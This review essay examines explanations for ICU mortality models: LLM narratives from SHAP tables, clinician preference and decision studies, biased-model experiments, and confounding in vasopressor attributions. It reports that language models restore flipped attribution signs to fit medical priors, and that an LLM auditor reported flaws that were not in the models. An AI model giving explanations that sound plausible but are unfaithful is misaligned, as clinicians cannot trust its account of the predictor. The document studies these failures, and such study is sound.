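The researchers removed or corrected implausible values before giving the data to the language model that wrote the explanations, but XGBoost, which made the predictions, used the original values. A faulty blood pressure reading could therefore have raised the predicted risk without appearing in the prompt. After the cleaning, mean blood pressure was missing for 84.7% of the test patients and lactate for 81.5%.

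### Separating medical knowledge from the predictor's reasoning

Suppose two predictors both give the invented patient a 32% risk of death, one using lactate and blood pressure and the other using only age. In the design used by Zhu and colleagues, the language model would receive the same prompt for both. It would probably write about shock each time, because medical texts link a high lactate and low blood pressure to death. That explanation would be correct only for the first predictor, and a physician could not tell from reading it whether it was correct.

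A language model that is given attributions can explain a prediction correctly, but it may not follow them. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) tested this with SHAP tables for predictions about football awards, credit risk and student grades. They reversed the order of the four most important inputs and flipped every sign, so that a table might show that scoring goals lowered a team's chance of an award. A faithful explanation would repeat the flipped signs, but the four language models they tested changed 15 to 31% of them back to the original direction, when ordinary errors would explain only about 4%. In the student predictions, the models most often restored the sign for past course failures, where the flipped sign was especially implausible.

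The language models tested were from 2024, and newer ones may follow the table more closely. The test would be easy to repeat on ICU predictions. It would also suit TI-SAE, where researchers could replace a patient's patterns with another patient's and see whether the text changes accordingly. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that medical knowledge can let their writer produce fluent explanations from any source, and that they did not measure this directly.

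A checking step can catch some of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracts each input's rank, sign and value from the text, compares them with the SHAP table and sends the text back for correction. This keeps the text consistent with the table, but if the SHAP values misrepresent the predictor, the corrected text will too.

A stronger test changes the predictor. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict outcomes after a stroke. Some flaws reversed the effect of a known risk factor. For example, if an irregular heartbeat raised the log-odds of a bad outcome by 0.4 before the change, it lowered them by 0.4 afterward. An explainer that relied only on medical knowledge would get the direction of the effect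 wrong, so it has to examine the predictor.

The explainer, GPT-6 Astra, had no access to the models' code or to patients' records, but it could submit made-up patients and see the predictions. It typically ran 12 pieces of code per audit and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A program written to find the flaws found all 24.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15% of all 1,089 described something that was not in the model. A hospital using a language model this way would still have to test each reported problem on the predictor.

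## Whether explanations help clinicians decide

Clinicians tend to like explanations in full sentences. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) showed 32 clinical workers four kinds of explanation for predictions of death in hospital. Fifteen preferred text written by a language model, although it was the explanation least connected to the model that made the prediction.

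### Four explanations of a mortality prediction

The predictions came from UmlsBERT, a language model trained on MIMIC-III notes and medical vocabulary. Hou and Wang trained it further to predict death from the admission note, which covers the patient's complaint, history, medications, allergies and physical examination. Its micro-F1, which for a yes/no outcome is the same as accuracy, was 87.9%. Predicting survival for every patient would have been 89.6% accurate, because 8,797 of the 9,822 patients in the test data survived. The model did better than this baseline on macro-F1, which gives both outcomes equal weight, scoring 0.66 against 0.47.

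The explanations took these forms:

- LIME coloured the words that pushed the prediction toward death or survival, in darker shades for stronger effects.
- Attention highlighted the 30% of words with the largest attention weights.
- A search found the three most similar patients in the training data and marked the medical terms that matched.
- GPT-4 received the note and the predicted outcome, and wrote three reasons for the prediction and three against it.

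Hou and Wang recruited the participants on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Twenty-five were nurses and three were doctors. Most had more than five years of clinical experience, but the study did not require them to work in intensive care.

| Explanation | First choice of | Common praise | Common complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 text | 15 | Easy to follow (16 people), accurate (15) | Jargon, weak reasons |
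| LIME | 12 | Matched their own thinking (14) | Irrelevant or repeated words |
| Similar patients | 5 | Helpful for clinical tasks (7) | Poor matches or highlights (14) |
| Attention | 0 | Simple single colour (9) | Irrelevant words (21) |

(The five is what remains after the other first choices. The paper also gives similar patients an average rank of 4 out of 4 for real clinical use, which would mean that everybody put it last, so one of the figures must be something other than what it seems.)

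Participants approved when LIME highlighted "intubated" and "unresponsive", and objected when attention highlighted "of" and "with". Some thought seeing similar patients could help with planning treatment or supporting a diagnosis. One found GPT-4's argument based on a medication allergy weak, and another wanted the text to mention high doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. Several thought the text could be useful when talking to patients and families.

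Hou and Wang count an explanation as "accurate" if it agreed with what the clinician expected, which is a measure of plausibility. The network may have put a large attention weight on the word "of". If so, the highlight correctly showed the attention weights, though not necessarily what drove the prediction. GPT-4 received only the note and the predicted outcome, so its text has the same weakness as the explanations that Zhu and colleagues tested.

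The similar-patient method has a less obvious problem, because the search returned only patients whose outcome matched the prediction. If 17 of the 20 patients most like this one survived but the model predicts death, the clinician sees three patients who died and none of the survivors. More participants said that this method and GPT-4's text increased their trust than said the highlights did, and Hou and Wang take this as a reason to include such evidence in explanations. Showing the nearest patients regardless of outcome would provide real evidence, because their outcomes could count against the prediction.

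Hou and Wang also checked the examples beforehand to keep out obviously wrong or irrelevant content. That is reasonable in a study of preferences, but it means the study can't show whether clinicians would notice a bad explanation.

### Liking, understanding and deciding

A high rating shows that a clinician likes an explanation, but not that the clinician understands the model or makes better decisions. Researchers could test understanding by changing one fact in the note and asking the clinician what the model would now predict. To test decisions, they have to compare those made with and without the explanation against a known right answer. Hou and Wang's study, the six-physician survey of the graph model and the four clinicians' ratings of TI-SAE included neither test. Even the time savings in Hou and Wang's study are the participants' own estimates.

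*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested explanations of suggested staff rosters, which involve real hospital decisions but not patient care. Participants welcomed the explanations, and some linked them to greater trust. Yet the explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted the suggestions or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the explanation and spent less time on the shift plan itself. The paper compares this to "placebic" explanations, which raise trust regardless of their content.

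A physician given a mortality prediction might read the list of contributing factors instead of the patient's chart. The decision would then be less well informed, even if the physician liked the list.

### What ICU and emergency clinicians asked for

For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed six ICU clinicians and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. Half were in residency training, and all were familiar with machine-learning tools. The ICU clinicians imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not thought at risk of one, and the emergency clinicians imagined a high-risk score for a patient who looked well.

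The interviewees mainly saw an explanation as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would serve that purpose quite well, but it would not help clinicians find out whether the model is wrong.

They had more specific wishes too, and the scores used in the MIMIC and eICU studies cover only some of them:

| What the clinicians wanted to know or have | Benchmark score that measures it |
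| --- | --- |
| The variables behind this patient's prediction | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, cumulative prediction difference |
| The change in the patient that led to the prediction | Partly, in tests of methods such as DeltaSHAP |
| Agreement with medical evidence | Partly, in comparisons with SOFA or published findings |
| How certain this prediction is | None (calibration tests the predictor) |
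| What the model did not know about the patient | None |
| A next step, such as a test or a visit to the bedside | None |
| A short explanation that is quick to read | None (running time measures the computer) |

Even the test in the first row only loosely matches clinical use. The shared MIMIC-III test replaces up to 298 numbers per patient, and a clinician responding to an alarm will not read 298 attributions. A method could rank the top five inputs badly and still score well over the whole set.

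Clinicians also want an explanation to suggest a next step, so a true statement may not be worth showing. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of age, which may be the most important input but is useless to highlight if staff would treat patients of any age the same way. The clinicians liked the idea of seeing similar patients for difficult diagnoses, but not in the ICU or emergency department, where there is no time to read about them.

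One of the evaluation criteria that Tonekaboni and colleagues propose conflicts with faithfulness. It reasonably requires explanations to change when the prediction changes, but it also requires them to stay the same when the model's design varies. Stenwig and colleagues' four models responded to fever in opposite ways, so a method that gave the same explanation for all of them would meet the second requirement but be wrong about at least one model.

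Clinicians may also ask for information in an interview that they would not look at during a shift. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one participant would open the explanation only if the prediction disagreed with their own impression. This habit is efficient, but it doesn't help when the clinician and the model make the same mistake. If both wrongly consider a patient safe, the clinician won't open the explanation.

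A plausible explanation can also mislead clinicians who initially disagree with a model. One senior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that a plausible explanation for an unexpected alert would make them rethink. This helps when the alert is right, but the explanation also makes a wrong alert more persuasive.

### Can an explanation justify one decision?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that explanations can't help clinicians decide, at least with current methods. Their article, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, distinguishes between how developers and clinicians use explanations. A developer who looks at explanations for thousands of patients can discover that a model relies on something it shouldn't. A clinician with one patient sees only one explanation. It shows what the model used but not whether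 using it was right in this case, so the clinician has to judge that by intuition. They concluded that hospitals should rely on thorough validation, testing the model's predictions on patients it has not seen, including patients from other hospitals.

Other critics compare AI with drugs. Physicians prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials have shown that they work. On this view, a model with good trial results needs no explanation, and an explanation can't substitute for those results.

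Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, collected seven such criticisms and replied to each. They accept that explanations can be wrong, that people misread them, and that they don't replace an evaluation of the model. They reply to Ghassemi and colleagues mainly by arguing that the objection applies mostly to images. When a heatmap highlights a kidney on a scan, nobody knows whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. Entries in a patient's record have a clear meaning, so if an explanation names glucose and body mass index, a clinician can consider whether those are sensible reasons and report the problem if they aren't.

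They also reject the comparison with drugs, arguing that AI is more like an X-ray machine, which hospitals let only trained specialists operate because someone has to know how it can fail. Trials are slow and expensive, so discarding implausible models before testing them on patients would help. Models can also become unreliable when the data change, which a trial completed two years earlier would not reveal.

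Both sides want validation, but they disagree about whether a clinician can learn anything reliable from the explanation of a single prediction. Cinà and colleagues regard the clinician who checks explanations as part of the system that catches faults, while Ghassemi and colleagues think that clinician is guessing.

The ICU studies partly support both sides. Cinà and colleagues are right that "lactate" is easier to interpret than a patch of pixels, but a clinician can know what a variable means without knowing how the model used it. If an explanation named glucose in Pias and colleagues' LSTM, or a respiratory diagnosis coded after discharge, a clinician would understand the explanation and approve a faulty model. On the other hand, if brain death topped the list of variables, a clinician would spot the problem at once from a single patient's explanation.

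The need for an explanation may also depend on what is at stake. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of the arguments on decision-support systems, reports that some authors think a recommendation with far-reaching consequences needs more justification, while a region with few specialists might reasonably accept an unexplained tool if it would otherwise have no expertise at all. By that standard, a model that helps plan bed use needs less explanation than one that influences whether to continue treatment, even if both predict from the same record.

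### Explanations of a deliberately biased model

The disagreement is partly about facts, which an experiment can test. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. The participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They assessed two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a reasonable model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see explanations with the predictions.

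The biased models relied on irrelevant characteristics. One gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The explanations were heatmaps on the X-ray, and for this model they highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Explanations should help most in a case like this, where they accurately show what the model relied on and clinicians can see that it is a poor basis for diagnosing pneumonia.

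Alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Adding the reported changes to this baseline gives:

| AI model | Without explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding heatmap explanations recovered 2.3 of those points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may therefore have helped by several points or not at all, but it is very unlikely that they made up the whole loss. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it while looking at a heatmap that highlighted bones.

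Jabbour comments that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A clinician who sees a collarbone highlighted on an X-ray has to work out that the model is estimating age. If the model used a patient record, the explanation could list "age", and the bias might be easier to spot. Cinà and colleagues claim this advantage for records, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test it, because they used X-rays rather than MIMIC-III or eICU. They also asked for a diagnosis, not a risk of death or a length of stay.

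I would not expect the advantage to be large for mortality, though.

Old age raises the risk of dying in an ICU, so an explanation that lists age first looks sensible even when the model gives age far too much weight.

### Other experiments on decisions

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of its included studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The surgeons completed the three conditions in that order, so some of the improvement may come from practice or a second look.

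*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly reports that, across the wider literature, almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to AI advice but don't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. It cites a study of skin diagnoses in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. A nurse in Rahman and colleagues' interviews thought that junior staff need explanations most. Junior staff may also be the most easily misled by a bad explanation.

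The form of the advice can matter more than the reasons behind it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an online experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental-health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased model recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When a similarly biased model only flagged a feature of the case, without a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased. A mortality model could likewise display "lactate rising, blood pressure falling" without recommending an action, although the participants in this experiment were not treating patients.

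Studies of AI advice in intensive care need a finer measure than whether the physician agrees with the AI, because treatment is rarely a choice between two options. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a randomised experiment with critical care physicians, placed the possible treatments for each written case on a grid, and experts scored the quality of each one. The researchers could then distinguish physicians who chose a treatment the AI had mentioned from those who chose a neighbouring one. Advice can shift a decision even when the physician does not accept it, and a count of agreements would miss that shift.

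Experiments of this kind also need a control for the placebo effect. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* included such a control in ten cases. Clinicians chose an insulin dose alone, then with the AI's suggested dose, and then with the dose and an explanation in which the researchers had randomly shuffled the inputs and their contributions without telling the clinicians. If a shuffled explanation changes decisions as much as a real one, the explanation's content isn't causing the change.

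The same design would suit mortality prediction. Clinicians could estimate the risk of death for MIMIC-III patients whose outcomes are known, using predictions from a sound model and from one with a planted fault. Each prediction would come with either real or shuffled attributions. Real attributions would be useful if they made clinicians follow the sound model more, and the faulty one less, than shuffled ones did. None of the decision experiments described here tested explanations of death or length-of-stay predictions from ICU records.

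### Sixty-four explained sepsis models

Published models rarely reach such a test. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies that predicted death or other outcomes in adults with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these studies, 69 used MIMIC data and 26 used eICU data.

| What the study included | Studies out of 75 |
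| --- | --- |
| Some form of explanation | 64 |
| Calibration | 38 |
| Decision-curve analysis or another test of clinical utility | 37 |
| Validation on external data | 27 |
| Prospective evaluation | 3 |

Most of the explanations were SHAP values or other importance scores, computed after training and averaged over all patients. Few studies connected them to a risk threshold, a treatment decision or a change in what clinicians did. Mazza and colleagues conclude that explanations are common but seldom lead to action. They judged 45 of the studies to have a high risk of bias and none to have a clearly low risk.

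The 37 tests of clinical utility might seem to fill the gap, but they mostly concern the prediction. Decision-curve analysis asks whether acting on a model's alarms would do more good than harm. For $n$ patients and an alarm threshold $p_t$,

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{n} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

A threshold of 20% means the hospital would accept four false alarms for each true one. If a model raises alarms for 30 of 100 patients and 10 of those 30 die, the net benefit is 0.10 − 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. Net benefit is calculated as if staff act on every alarm, and the formula has no term for the explanation, so removing every SHAP plot from the paper would not change the result.

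In a study of a sepsis warning system cited by *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, 180 nurses and 107 providers (broadly, the clinicians who decide on treatment) assessed 362 alerts. Only 30% of the nurses and 9% of the providers said an alert had changed the patient's management. Explanations might raise those figures, but whether that would be an improvement depends on which alerts people started to follow.

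### Why a predictor of death is not a target for treatment

Vasopressors are often among the most important inputs to the sepsis models. A clinician who wants an explanation to suggest a next step could read "high vasopressor dose raises risk" as advice to lower the dose. *To explain or not to explain?* warns more generally that clinicians may mistake an association found by a model for a cause.

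Made-up figures for 200 patients show how badly it can go. Half are in severe shock, and physicians give most of these patients a high dose:

| Condition | Dose | Patients | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe shock | High | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| Severe shock | Low | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Milder shock | High | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Milder shock | Low | 80 | 12 (15%) |

In this example, the high dose lowers the death rate by ten percentage points in severe shock and by five in milder shock. But 42 of the 100 patients on a high dose died, compared with 24 of the 100 on a low dose, because the high-dose group contains most of the sickest patients. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, meaning that the reason for giving the treatment is also a reason the patient may die.

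A model given only the dose correctly predicts a risk of 42% for a high dose and 24% for a low one. With the low dose as the baseline, the Shapley value of a high dose is +0.18, which is perfectly faithful to the model. If a physician lowers the dose for a patient in severe shock, the predicted risk falls from 42% to 24%, but the patient's real risk rises from 50% to 60%.

Adding the severity of shock to the model would reverse the sign. For a patient in severe shock, moving from a low to a high dose would then lower the prediction by 0.10. Real records capture severity only partly, through measurements such as lactate and blood pressure, and physicians also raise the dose because of things they see but don't record. The sign of the attribution can therefore depend on which other variables the researchers included.

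The example assumes that the drug works. In other patients a high dose may do harm, and the attribution would be positive for them too. To find out whether a high dose helps or harms, researchers need a trial that assigns doses at random, or an analysis that accounts convincingly for why each patient got their dose. Cinà and colleagues, who defend explanations, agree that attributions describe a cause only if the model is causal, which ordinary mortality models are not.

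A feature can predict death without causing it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a mortality model, trained on MIMIC-III by Deasy and colleagues, that treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign of imminent death. No hospital would restrict these visits to reduce mortality. A vasopressor dose is more dangerous as an explanation because ICU physicians adjust it every day and might change it on the mistaken assumption that it caused the predicted risk.

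A physician can still act on an explanation that highlights a rising vasopressor dose by looking for the reason the patient needs more of the drug. There may be bleeding that nobody has found or an infection that the antibiotics don't cover. Tonekaboni and colleagues list collecting more data as one next step an explanation might suggest, and it can make sense to order a scan or another blood test even if the dose itself isn't what is killing the patient.
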